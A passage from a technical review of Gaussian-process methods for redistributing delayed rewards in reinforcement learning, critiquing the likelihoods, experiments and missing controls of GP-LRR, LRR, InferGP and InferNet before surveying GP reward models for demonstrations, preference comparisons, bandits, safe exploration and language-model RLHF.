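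As ℓ grows, the precision weights become equal if some noise remains, and GP-LRR turns into ordinary regression with a different weight for each trajectory. Without noise, the weights grow in magnitude and alternate in sign. For the three steps on a line, they are 25.3, −49.0 and 25.3 when neighbours have correlation 0.99.

Xiao and Yu start the length scale ℓ at 0.1, 1, 10 or the median distance between pairs in early trajectories. The agent does best with a starting value of 10 on HalfCheetah and a medium value on Walker2d (a two-legged walker), so the starting value still matters after training. They acknowledge that no setting is universal, even with adaptive optimisation. They plot the agent's returns but not the fitted length scales, so the plots don't show whether ℓ kept growing or barely moved.

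### The likelihood can grow without bound

At the σ that minimizes it, LRR's loss for a step is log |e| + ½, where e is the error. This is 0.5 for an error of 1, −1.8 for an error of 0.1 and −6.4 for an error of 0.001, and it keeps falling without limit as the error approaches zero. If the error is exactly zero, no σ minimizes the loss, because every smaller σ gives a lower loss.

GP-LRR has the same defect. If δ and all the standard deviations in K_σ both shrink tenfold, the fit term stays the same, while the log-determinant term falls by T log 10, or about 2,300 for a thousand-step episode. The exact likelihood of the return is also unbounded, but its loss would fall by only 2.3, because the return enters it as one observation instead of a thousand.

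*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) explains how networks reach this state. A large enough network can fit every training point, even when the data are noisy. As the errors approach zero, only the log-variance term contributes to the variance gradient, and it drives the predicted variances to zero at an accelerating rate. A reward network has even more freedom because it can adjust a thousand outputs to match one number per episode.

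The literature suggests several ways to limit the damage:

- *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) studies how such models behave under different strengths of regularisation, but the right strengths take tuning, which *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* considers often infeasible for large models.
- *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* instead fits the variance on data that the mean has not seen. For a reward model, this would mean setting some trajectories aside.
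- A prior on the length scale can keep it finite, as Karvonen and Oates prove, though they call the approach rather arbitrary because the prior then determines the estimate.

Ober and colleagues extend their warning to any method that fits more than a handful of parameters by marginal likelihood. In one of their examples, with 200 data points, a neural network inside a Gaussian process overfitted more than the same network trained on squared error. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) traces such failures to networks that can move the kernel's inputs arbitrarily close together. GP-LRR avoids this cause of failure because its kernel compares states and actions directly, but its mean function is still a neural network fitted by marginal likelihood. The log-determinant penalises a flexible kernel but not the network that supplies the agent's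 rewards, so calling it an "Occam factor" overstates its effect.

### Different splits, same loss

For a fixed kernel, GP-LRR's loss depends on the predicted rewards only through the return error δ. If a trajectory's return is 6, the splits (6, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) both give δ = 0 and therefore the same loss. Fitting the kernel parameters can't separate them either, because the matrix K depends on the states and actions. These are the same for both splits, so the same parameters are best for both. More episodes help only as much as they do in ordinary regression. Two reward functions with the same return error on every stored trajectory always have the same loss.

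The expected loss in LRR has the same property. For given standard deviations, it depends on the means only through δ.

Exact conditioning does distinguish between splits, because its prior applies to the rewards themselves. The table shows the three-step episode with correlation 0.8 between steps 1 and 2, zero prior mean and no noise. A higher prior penalty means the split is less plausible.

| Split | GP-LRR loss (without the constant) | Prior penalty rᵀK⁻¹r |
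|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | −0.51 | 100 |
| (0, 0, 6) | −0.51 | 36 |
| (1.58, 1.58, 2.84), where GP-LRR ends with a lookup table | −0.51 | 10.85 |
| (2, 2, 2) | −0.51 | 8.44 |
| (2.35, 2.35, 1.30), the posterior mean | −0.51 | 7.83 |

The prior makes (6, 0, 0) about 10²⁰ times less plausible than (2, 2, 2). It does little against the other standard trivial solution, the equal split, which is still about three-quarters as plausible as the best split and is itself the best when all the rows of K have the same sum.

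GP-LRR's precision weights affect which of the tied solutions it reaches during training. But once the predictions add up to the return, δ is zero and so is the gradient for every mean, so a network that starts at (6, 0, 0) stays there. Adding the prior penalty for the network's own predictions to the loss would break the tie, and GP-LRR already factorises the matrix this penalty would need. RRD's variance penalty also breaks the tie, but it favours equal shares.

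### What the uncertainty can still do

Giving noisy data less weight is sensible when the noise is real. Suppose we have only two measurements of a reward, with noise standard deviations of 1 and 10. Their plain average has a standard deviation of 5.0, while weighting each measurement by its inverse variance reduces this to 1.0. LRR could benefit similarly when returns are more predictable in some situations than in others, such as when human judges disagree about certain kinds of episode. Seitzer and colleagues accept this use and object only when the variance reflects a poor fit.

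The uncertainty term has little opportunity to help on the MuJoCo benchmarks, because their rewards contain almost no noise and a large return error usually means that the model has not learned something yet. GP-LRR is also less selective than LRR. All its trajectories share one noise variance, so it can reduce the updates when errors are large overall but can't identify the episodes with unreliable returns.

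Xiao and Yu also claim that predictive uncertainty prevents overconfident rewards in poorly explored regions. With exact conditioning, the variance does stay high where the agent has little experience. But GP-LRR builds each matrix from the distances between the steps of a single trajectory. Two trajectories with the same distances therefore get the same matrix, even if one is in a region the agent has visited a thousand times and the other is in a region it had never visited before.

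Adapting the smoothness could work if the data contained evidence about it. With separate scores for segments of an episode, the fit term could stop ℓ from growing too long. Comparisons between episodes also provide some evidence. In the earlier two-episode example, the returns were evidence against a very long length scale, but GP-LRR doesn't make such comparisons.

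## Measured comparisons with independent-reward regression

The equations give several reasons to doubt that GP-LRR's kernel helps, but they describe lookup tables and idealised networks. Only experiments can show how well an agent learns in practice. A clean experiment would use the same reward network, episodes and learning algorithm with and without covariance between steps. None of the four published studies does this, and each measures something somewhat different.

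| Study | Method tested | Compared with | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizsoltani and colleagues, 2019 | InferGP | True per-step rewards, and the return left at the end | Do agents learn better from inferred rewards than from one delayed reward? |
| Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2021 | InferNet, a regression network | InferGP, among others | Does regression recover rewards as well as one particular Gaussian process? |
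| Xiao and Jiao, 2025 | LRR | RRD | Does LRR as a whole beat regression on sampled steps? |
| Xiao and Yu, 2026 | GP-LRR | Delayed reward, IRCR and RRD | Does GP-LRR as a whole beat three older approaches? |

### Inferred rewards against one delayed reward

Azizsoltani and colleagues first tested InferGP in games where they could hide the true per-step rewards, infer them from the totals, and check the result. The simplest was a grid world with walls, in which the agent collects rewards of +1, 0 or −1 on its way to the opposite corner. With enough episodes, the root mean squared error of the inferred rewards settled at 0.14 when the reward depended on the state alone, and at 0.08 when the reward also depended on the action and the next state.

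Azizsoltani and colleagues then trained agents on one to 250 episodes and averaged the results over 200 rounds. Agents that learned from inferred rewards did much better than agents that learned from the delayed return, and they also did better than agents that learned from the true rewards. The researchers credit InferGP's treatment of noise and uncertainty. Another possible reason is that a smooth kernel gives some reward to cells near a rewarded one, which can lead the agent towards it.

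Azizsoltani and colleagues recorded 200,000 steps of random play in each of eight Atari games and trained a deep Q-network, which estimates action values from the screen image, on each kind of reward. Inferred rewards led to much better play than delayed rewards in every game except Alien and ChopperCommand. They suspect that 200,000 steps were too few for ChopperCommand.

Their counts of successes are harder to reconcile. In the abstract, they report that inferred rewards did at least as well as true rewards in seven of the nine games, including the grid world. In the results section, they report five of the eight Atari games as "close to" the true-reward score and two games as above it. They also don't name the kernel, which matters a great deal when the states are images, because two screens can differ in very few pixels and still have very different rewards.

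These experiments support reward redistribution in general, but they don't show whether correlation helps, because IRCR also beats delayed rewards by a wide margin without a kernel. A regression network trained on the same episodes would have been the relevant baseline.

### Students and patients

The same paper reports two applications in which nobody knows the true per-step rewards. One is a tutoring program for logic, which decides whether a student should solve the next problem or study a worked example. The training data were 786 logs of students using the program, with an average of more than 19 decisions per log. Azizsoltani and colleagues trained one policy on delayed rewards and one on inferred rewards, then tried them in an undergraduate mathematics course. Students in spring 2018 got either the delayed-reward policy or random choices, and students that autumn got either the inferred-reward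 policy or random choices.

Neither policy did significantly better than random choices on any measure of learning. Azizsoltani and colleagues point out that random choices are a strong baseline because educational research recommends alternating between problems and worked examples. When they split the students by prior competence, they found an interaction between competence and policy in the autumn trial (p = 0.033). Among stronger students, the 20 with the inferred-reward policy scored higher than the 22 with random choices (p = 0.024), while weaker students showed no difference.

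This is weak evidence for the inferred rewards. The researchers tested for the interaction in both trials, and if neither policy had any effect, at least one of two independent tests would reach p < 0.05 about 10% of the time. The two policies were also never compared in the same trial, so the study can't show that one is better than the other. Before the trials, both policies had looked reasonable on expected cumulative reward, an estimate from recorded data of the total reward a policy would earn, but that estimate did not predict the classroom results.

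The second application is sepsis treatment, using the hospital records described earlier. The records came from one American health system, and 83.2% of the measurements were missing before the researchers filled the gaps. Doctors could give antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and oxygen in any combination. The delayed rewards follow the stages of the disease, from ±1 for infection to ±1,000 for septic shock and ±10,000 for death. The negative reward applies when a patient enters a stage, and the positive reward applies when the patient recovers from it.

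| Policy | Expected cumulative reward, delayed | Expected cumulative reward, inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −267.6 | −134.3 |
| Fitted to the doctors' recorded actions | −157 | −96.3 |
| Deep Q-network | 4.5 | 23.6 |

Azizsoltani and colleagues warn that this metric is unreliable for comparing policies with different rewards. In the middle row, for example, both figures describe the same doctors treating the same patients, yet they differ by about 61 points because the reward scales differ. The researchers therefore compare reward types only by how quickly the network converges, and it converged faster with inferred rewards. This is still weak evidence, since a network can converge quickly on a poor policy.

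They also checked how often the doctors' treatment resembled each policy. It resembled the inferred-reward policy in 20.6% of visits without shock and 9.7% of visits with shock, and the delayed-reward policy in 1.3% and 2.4%, respectively. The sample contains equal numbers of both kinds of visit, so the shock rate was about 32% among visits that resembled the inferred-reward policy, compared with 50% overall.

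Doctors choose treatments according to how ill the patient already is. Vasopressors go mostly to patients who are close to shock, so a policy that seldom recommends them would resemble the treatment of healthier patients even if it helped no one. The comparison suggests that the inferred-reward policy learned something about what doctors do, but it doesn't establish that following the policy would prevent shock.

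### Exact conditioning against a regression network

InferNet is the most direct comparison with regression in this literature. Its network takes one state-action pair at a time and outputs one reward, and training minimises the squared return error. The grid-world network has three layers of 256 units. The network has no memory of earlier steps, and its loss has no term for correlation between rewards. In online use, Sanz Ausin and colleagues first train it on randomly played episodes, then keep training it while the agent learns, using up to 500 stored episodes.

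The test against InferGP uses a fixed set of random episodes in the 14 × 7 grid, where five cells are worth +1, four are worth −1 and the rest are worth nothing. With 100 or more episodes, InferNet recovered the true rewards slightly better, and noise widened the gap:

| | Reward error without noise | Reward error with noise (standard deviation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| InferNet | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| InferGP | 0.15 | 0.5 |

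Without noise, the gap between the two methods had little effect on the Q-learning agent, which needed about 150 episodes to reach the optimal policy with either method, compared with ten when it saw the true rewards. With noise, all the agents got worse, and Sanz Ausin and colleagues say only that InferNet "seems" the best option. InferNet's training time increased far more slowly than InferGP's as the dataset grew.

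The Gaussian process's error of 0.5 in the noisy case is suspiciously large for a method that is supposed to handle noise well. If random play visits the 98 cells about equally often, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of √(9/98), or about 0.30. For that error to reach 0.5, a quarter of all steps would have to land on rewarded cells. When its prior and noise variance are right, exact conditioning should on average do no worse than predicting the prior mean, so the most likely explanation is that some setting was wrong.

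The noise variance is an obvious candidate. Crossing the grid takes at least 19 steps. If each reward has noise with standard deviation 0.3, the noise in a 19-step return has standard deviation 0.3 × √19, or 1.3. Suppose two cells are both worth zero. One episode visits the first cell ten times and the second nine times, another visits them nine and ten times, and the noise happens to make the returns 1.3 and −1.3. InferGP then infers these rewards for the two cells:

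| Noise variance of the return | Prior variance of a reward | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 and −1.3 |
| 1.71 (correct) | 1 | 0.48 and −0.48 |
| 1.71 (correct) | 0.09 (close to the true variance in this grid) | 0.07 and −0.07 |

Without a noise term, InferGP fits all the noise as reward. Regression has some protection even without such a term, because gradient descent first fits the quantities that the episodes measure well. For a lookup table in this example, it would fit the sum of the two rewards 361 times faster than their difference, so stopping early leaves most of the noise unfitted.

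The kernel may also have been wrong. The rewarded cells are isolated spots in a grid of zeros, so a kernel that links neighbouring cells would impose a smoothness that the rewards don't have. Sanz Ausin and colleagues list InferNet's settings down to the learning rate and batch size, but give neither the kernel nor the noise variance for InferGP. Azizsoltani, who led the work on InferGP, is a co-author of the InferNet paper, which makes a careless implementation less likely. Even so, I would not take the noisy result as evidence that exact conditioning is worse in general. It shows that regression can match a Gaussian process on a small problem, and beat one whose kernel and noise variance were not reported.

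The paper also repeats the sepsis study with a simpler set of four treatments. In the test data, the shock rate fell almost steadily as treatment agreed more closely with InferNet's policy, and it reached the lowest level of any policy. The rate fell less steadily with InferGP's policy and showed no useful trend with the delayed-reward policy. In the 2019 study, the rate had fallen almost steadily with InferGP, so the result seems to depend on how the researchers set up the treatments and features. The objection about severity applies to both studies.

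InferNet's online experiments have no Gaussian-process baseline, because InferGP takes too much computation for them, but they show how far plain regression can go. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and every step is worth 1, InferNet matched true rewards over 20 runs. The correct answer there is an equal share for every step. Across 40 Atari games, it beat delayed rewards in 32 and did at least as well as true rewards in eight. After Sanz Ausin and colleagues added noise to every reward, the counts became 30 and 23. Scores for four of the games show how uneven the results are:

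| Game | True rewards | InferNet | Delayed | True rewards, noisy | InferNet, noisy | Delayed, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 93 | 83 | 40 | 51 | 80 | 42 |
| Freeway | 32 | 21.7 | 3.4 | 4 | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| Breakout | 42 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Pong | 19.5 | −20.8 | −17 | −18.5 | −20.9 | −20.7 |

In Pong, InferNet learned practically nothing. In Breakout, it scored about twice as high with noise as without, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs. The separate test of noise levels averages only two runs per setting. Sanz Ausin and colleagues used a small replay buffer and ended an episode whenever the player lost a life, so these scores aren't comparable with other Atari results, including InferGP's.

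### LRR against sampled regression

Xiao and Jiao tested LRR on BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker2d. They replaced the per-step rewards with their sum, given at the end of the episode, and used Soft Actor-Critic as the agent. Their only baseline was RRD, with 64 sampled steps per episode. They argue that other comparisons were unnecessary because Ren and colleagues had already compared RRD with IRCR and RUDDER.

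The results are learning curves. Xiao and Jiao first claim that LRR consistently outperforms RRD across the six tasks, and then that it does so on "the majority" of them. They don't state how many runs each curve averages, which matters because two runs of the same algorithm on these tasks can give very different results. All the experiments use the Gaussian version, so the skew-normal version remains untested.

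Even if LRR's advantage is real, it has at least two possible causes besides the probabilistic model. With four 1,000-step episodes, LRR predicts 4,000 rewards per update and RRD only 256. RRD's sampling also adds the variance penalty that pulls its rewards towards equal shares, and LRR has no such penalty. Regression on all the steps would have both advantages without a probabilistic model. Xiao and Jiao prove that LRR reduces to this regression when every standard deviation is 1 and the targets contain no sampling noise, so they could have run it as a control by making those two changes to their program.

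### GP-LRR on four simulated robots

Xiao and Yu tested GP-LRR on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, again with one reward at the end of each episode. The baselines are Soft Actor-Critic with the delayed reward, IRCR, and RRD with 64 sampled steps. All use the same Soft Actor-Critic settings. The curves average five runs with different random starts, evaluated every 5,000 steps, and the shading shows the standard deviation. Xiao and Yu report that GP-LRR, with an RBF kernel, outperforms every baseline on all four tasks.

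This experiment is better than the one for LRR because it has more baselines and a stated number of runs. GP-LRR's advantage over delayed rewards is plausible. Its advantage over RRD, like LRR's, could instead come from using every step of each trajectory.

Xiao and Yu's IRCR baseline gives each step the return divided by the episode's length, whereas the method published by Gangwani and colleagues bases each step's reward on the whole rescaled return. The difference matters in Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends early if the robot falls. Suppose the worst episode so far lasted 100 steps and returned 300, and the best lasted 1,000 steps and returned 3,000. Dividing by length gives 3 per step in both episodes. The published method gives 0 per step in the worst episode and 1 in the best, which is a much more direct signal that staying upright is better.

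The choice of tasks also favours GP-LRR. In a footnote, Xiao and Yu say they use only these four because not all MuJoCo environments suit the modelling of correlations. The results therefore can't show how often the method works. Xiao and Yu also don't explain how they judged which environments were suitable. The criterion can't have been the autocorrelation of the rewards, because they left out HumanoidStandup (0.97), Humanoid (0.78) and Ant (0.55) but included HalfCheetah (0.54).

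Xiao and Yu also find the gain most striking on HalfCheetah, and they attribute it to smooth dynamics and correlated rewards. However, HalfCheetah has by far the lowest autocorrelation between consecutive rewards of their four tasks, with the other three between 0.88 and 0.92. If this autocorrelation were the reason for the gain, HalfCheetah should have shown the smallest gain. The pattern weakens the argument that both papers use to motivate their methods, though it doesn't refute the use of a kernel over states and actions. The gap may also look larger simply because HalfCheetah's scores are higher, as they were with IRCR.

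### Changing the kernel and the length scale

Xiao and Yu repeated the experiment with the Matérn 3/2 and rational quadratic kernels. The RBF kernel did best on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer, and worst on Walker2d. They suggest that Walker2d's reward may contain sharp transitions that an infinitely smooth function can't fit. But Hopper's reward also includes a bonus that the robot loses when it falls, and the RBF kernel did best there.

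The kernel rankings could well be due to chance. If the three kernels were equally good and the rankings were random, one of them would come first on at least three of the four tasks a third of the time. Xiao and Yu used the RBF kernel throughout the main comparison rather than picking the best kernel for each task, which counts in GP-LRR's favour.

Changing the kernel also changes the precision weights by which GP-LRR multiplies the return error. For three equally spaced steps without noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, the weights are:

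| Kernel | Weight of each outer step | Weight of the middle step |
|---|---|---|
| RBF | 2.77 | −3.99 |
| Rational quadratic (α = 1) | 1.38 | −1.49 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 1.08 | −0.95 |

The two rougher kernels give less extreme updates, which could help on Walker2d whether or not the reward has sharp transitions. However, this does not explain why the RBF kernel does well on the other tasks.

One setting in the test of length scales comes close to the missing control. HalfCheetah has six motors, with commands between −1 and 1. Two random actions are typically a distance of about 2 apart, before counting differences in the robot's position and speed. With a length scale of 0.1, the RBF kernel gives such a pair a correlation of about e⁻²⁰⁰. The kernel matrix is practically a multiple of the identity matrix, so GP-LRR starts out as independent-reward regression over the whole trajectory. It should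 stay that way for a long time, because the gradient that adjusts the length scale contains the same tiny factor.

On Hopper and Swimmer, Xiao and Yu found either high variance or little sensitivity to the starting length scale. Those robots have fewer motors, so the argument applies less strictly, but a starting length scale of 0.1 should still remove most of the correlation. Removing it apparently made no clear difference. On Walker2d, a medium starting value did best.

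On HalfCheetah, a starting value of 10 did best. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the kernel matters, though it may not matter in the intended way. If every pair of steps in a thousand-step episode has correlation 0.6, and the signal and noise variances are both 1, the precision weights are all equal, as in ordinary regression, but about 300 times smaller than without correlation. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as giving the reward network a much lower learning rate. GP-LRR can overshoot when it takes several gradient steps on old targets, so smaller steps could well improve it. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its gradients, would cancel much of this effect.

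One could also compare the curves for a length scale of 0.1 with RRD's curves from the main experiment. If the 0.1 curves are already higher, much of the gain comes from using the whole trajectory. Xiao and Yu don't discuss this comparison.

### The missing controls

Six further experiments would separate the possible causes of GP-LRR's results:

- The same reward network with the kernel fixed to the identity matrix, trained on the same trajectories. This is the most important control, because any remaining difference would come from the covariance. It would have to match the size of the updates as well, for the reason just given.
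- LRR, which Xiao co-wrote and had already tested on all four robots. Comparing it with GP-LRR would show whether the Gaussian process improves on separate Gaussians.
- Exact conditioning on the return within each trajectory, with the same mean network and kernel. This would test the leave-one-out targets against the standard posterior at little extra cost.
- GRD and DIASter, two newer redistribution methods. GRD learns a causal model of how states and actions produce rewards, and DIASter is the method of Lin and colleagues, which splits trajectories in two. Xiao and Yu call RRD the state of the art, but their own review of earlier work describes GRD as outperforming both RRD and IRCR on MuJoCo tasks with delayed rewards.
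- Tasks where correlation should not help, such as Reacher and Pusher, with autocorrelations near zero. If GP-LRR gained as much there, correlation would be an unlikely explanation for its success.
- A direct check of the inferred rewards. MuJoCo computes a true reward at every step, so the researchers could measure the error of their estimates, as both InferGP papers do in the grid world. A learning curve mixes the quality of the rewards with everything else that affects the agent.

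There is no sign so far of an independent replication of GP-LRR or of a later paper that uses it as a baseline. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* instead uses RUDDER as its representative baseline in a small tabular problem. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to propose subgoals and a RUDDER-style method to divide the reward. It compares its return variance with that of LaRe, a redistribution method from 2025. Its argument for lower variance assumes that the contributions of different subgoals are almost uncorrelated, which is nearly the opposite of GP-LRR's assumption that per-step rewards are correlated.

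Anyone replicating these methods will first have to resolve some discrepancies in the papers. Xiao and Jiao's pseudo-code leaves the observed return out of the leave-one-out target, although their equation includes it, so a program that followed the pseudo-code literally would never use the return. In the GP-LRR paper, the pseudo-code updates the reward model after a set number of episodes, but the description of the experiments has an update every 100 environment steps, or ten times in a full-length episode. Xiao and Yu's released code should show which version produced the curves.

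## Other uses of Gaussian-process reward models

The agent in GP-LRR learns only from the mean of its reward model, so the model's uncertainty never affects its behavior. Researchers have also fitted Gaussian-process reward models to other kinds of feedback, and several of these methods use the posterior variance to choose the next question or action.

| Feedback | What receives a reward | Likelihood | Use of the posterior |
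|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated actions | Single states, with one process per action | Probit, on differences in action value | The mean trains a new policy |
| Comparisons of trajectories | Whole trajectories, described by a few features | Probit, on differences in reward | The variance helps choose the next question |
| Average reward of a group | Single options | Gaussian noise on the average | The variance helps choose the next group |
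| Comparisons of written answers | Whole answers, described by learned features | Logistic, on differences in reward | The variance helps choose questions or lowers uncertain rewards |

### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's actions, assuming the expert acts well. It has no returns to fit, so the rewards are even less determined than when returns are observed. For example, if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so an all-zero reward function fits any demonstration.

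*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) proposes two methods, both of which assume known transition probabilities. The simpler one puts a Gaussian prior on the rewards of a finite set of states, then looks for the most probable rewards under which the expert's action is best in every state. This optimization problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

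If the prior mean is the same for every state, the most probable rewards are as close to constant as the constraints allow, because shrinking all the differences in reward between states leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The method can therefore avoid a near-trivial solution only if its prior mean differs between states.

Their Gaussian-process method uses a separate process over states for each action, with an RBF kernel. A reward in one state is therefore evidence about the same action in similar states, but the prior has no correlation between different actions. If the expert chose action a over action b in state s, the likelihood of that choice is

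Φ((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and σ sets how noisy the choices are. This is the probit model. The expert's policy and the transition probabilities make each action value a weighted sum of rewards, so a demonstration, like a return, gives information about a sum. Finding the most probable rewards is again a convex problem.

The probit likelihood also favors nonzero rewards over the zero solution. Suppose the expert chooses once between two actions in the last step of a task, where an action's value is just its reward. With σ = 1 and independent priors of mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable rewards are 0.36 for the chosen action and −0.36 for the other. These rewards give the observed choice a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for equal rewards.

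Qiao and Beling tested both methods in grid worlds against an earlier method that assumes a linear reward function. Given the expert's complete policy, all three methods found rewards that reproduced it. On a 30 × 30 grid, reinforcement learning took 35 seconds to find a policy from the Gaussian-process rewards, 64 seconds with the simpler Gaussian prior and 75 seconds with the linear method. Qiao and Beling suggest that their rewards give the agent extra guidance along the way, and InferGP's smooth rewards may do the same.

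Qiao and Beling also tested whether the Gaussian process could predict rewards for states where the expert's actions were missing. In a simulation where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the method was given the expert's actions in only 60 of 120 states. With the resulting policy, the car escaped about as quickly as with a policy trained on the true reward. They also derive a posterior variance for unseen states, but the learner receives only the predicted rewards, as in GP-LRR.

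### Comparisons between trajectories

People often find it easier to choose between two trajectories than to score one or operate a robot. Benavoli and Azzimonti trace the use of Gaussian processes for such comparisons to Chu and Ghahramani (2005). *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to robots and uses the posterior to choose which trajectories to compare.

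Their Gaussian process gives one reward to a whole trajectory, described by a few features such as average speed and distance to the nearest car. The likelihood is the probit formula above, with the rewards of the two trajectories in place of the action values. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison, so they set the reward at one arbitrary point in feature space to zero and adjust the RBF kernel to match.

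Answers to comparisons do not have Gaussian noise, so the posterior over rewards is no longer Gaussian. Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the most probable rewards, with a covariance derived from the curvature of the log posterior there. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe more recent work showing that the exact posterior is a skewed Gaussian process, which can be sampled directly.

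Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters. Bıyık and colleagues choose it as follows:

1. For each candidate pair, compute the expected rewards μ₁ and μ₂ and the variance g of the difference between the two rewards. This variance is Var₁ + Var₂ − 2Cov₁₂, so it is small for two similar trajectories.
2. Compute the probability that the person will prefer the first trajectory, Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2σ² + g)), and the entropy of the answer. The entropy is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain.
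3. Subtract the average entropy that would remain if the reward function were known. This remainder comes from the person's own inconsistency, which no question can remove.
4. Ask about the pair with the largest difference.

The following example has a noise variance 2σ² of 1:

| Candidate pair | μ₁ − μ₂ | g | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
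| Two uncertain trajectories with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Two uncertain, uncorrelated trajectories | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Two well-understood trajectories of equal value | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Two well-understood trajectories, one clearly better | 2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The first four pairs would score equally if they were rated only by how unpredictable the answer is. Subtracting the person's inconsistency favours the third pair, where the answer depends most on rewards that are still uncertain under the model. Correlation affects the choice of pair directly because it reduces g for similar trajectories.

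As printed, the formula for the third step corresponds to half the noise variance used in the second step. If the model is certain that the rewards differ by σ, the formula gives an expected information of about 0.16 bits, although there is nothing left to learn. It correctly gives zero when both trajectories are the same.

Bıyık and colleagues first simulated a person's answers in a driving task and a task in which a robot hits a falling capsule into a basket. The simulated person's true reward was either linear or quadratic in the features. Over five runs of up to 200 questions, the Gaussian process learned quadratic rewards better than a linear model did. The linear model learned linear rewards faster, but the Gaussian process reached the same performance. Choosing the questions also led to faster learning than asking random ones.

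They then asked ten people to teach a real robot a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9, then answered 15 questions for each method. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot.

| Method | Accuracy on new comparisons | Rating of the robot's final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
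| Linear model, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The linear model was unlikely to do well when the best target was near the middle, because a linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed or angle. The comparison between the two Gaussian-process methods is more informative. They differ only in the questions asked, so it isolates the value of the uncertainty, which the GP-LRR experiments don't do. The study is small, however. Each person answered five test questions, so the accuracies correspond to about 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50.

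This model cannot assign credit within a trajectory. A per-step model could learn from the same answers if each trajectory's reward were the sum of its steps' rewards. The difference between two trajectories' rewards would then be a weighted sum of step rewards, with weight 1 for each step of one trajectory and −1 for each step of the other. InferGP's prior would still apply, but a probit likelihood would replace the Gaussian one. The rewards of steps shared by both trajectories would cancel, so the answer would provide no direct evidence about them.

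### Averages over groups of options

InferGP uses its posterior to fill in missing rewards, while Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of posterior to decide what to measure next. They study a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options but its choices don't lead to new states. Their Gaussian process models the rewards of individual options, and each measurement is the average reward of a few options in a region, plus Gaussian noise.

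The algorithm starts with one region that contains every option. In each round, it chooses the region with the highest value of

posterior mean + √β × posterior standard deviation + δ

where β controls how much the algorithm explores and δ limits how much the reward can vary within a region of that size. After a measurement, the algorithm updates the posterior. Once √β times the standard deviation is no larger than δ, more measurements of the same average would add little, so it splits the region into smaller ones.

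Suppose two regions of equal size have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2. With √β = 2, their upper estimates before adding δ are 0.7 and 0.9. The algorithm measures the second region, even though its mean reward is lower.

Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between the best single reward and the average reward of the region the algorithm finally recommends. If δ shrinks by a constant factor with each split, the bound after N measurements is of order (log N / N)^(1/(d + 2)), where d describes how many separate regions are nearly as good as the best. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes four times as many measurements if d = 0 and eight times as many if d = 1.

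They also ran simulations with up to 80 measurements and 30 runs per method. On both test functions, their algorithm outperformed an earlier Gaussian-process method and methods that ignore correlations between options. The test functions came from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the smoothness assumption is wrong.

A reinforcement learning agent has less freedom to choose its measurements, because to measure the total reward of a set of steps, it must first find a policy that reaches them all in one episode.

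### Exploring safely

The upper estimate suits an agent whose mistakes are tolerable. If some outcomes are dangerous, the agent can use the lower estimate instead and only take actions whose reward is very likely to stay above a minimum. When safety is separate from reward, one Gaussian process can model the reward and another the harm. The agent then looks for high rewards among actions whose upper estimate of harm is acceptable.

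Correlation lets the agent expand its safe set without trying dangerous actions first. Suppose the limit is a reward of 0, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent knows that one action earns exactly 2. A nearby action with correlation 0.9 has a posterior mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Its mean minus two standard deviations is 0.93, so the agent can try it. A more distant action with correlation 0.5 has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The same calculation gives −0.73, so the agent cannot try that action until it has tried others in between.

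Without correlations, the known action would provide no evidence about any other, and the agent could never leave its starting point. But relying on correlations makes safety depend on the kernel. If the length scale is too long, the agent may treat the distant action as though its correlation with the known one were 0.9 and try it too soon. In a sequential task, the agent also has to consider where an action leads, since a harmless step can end in a state with no safe way out.

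### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. The usual likelihood for the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other is a logistic function of the difference in reward.

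*RewardUQ* (2026) includes a way to add uncertainty to such a model that amounts to a Gaussian process. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding z, which is a list of numbers, and the reward is the weighted sum θᵀz. The weights θ have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance I/λ. It follows that the rewards of any set of answers are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between two of them is

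k = zᵀz′ / λ

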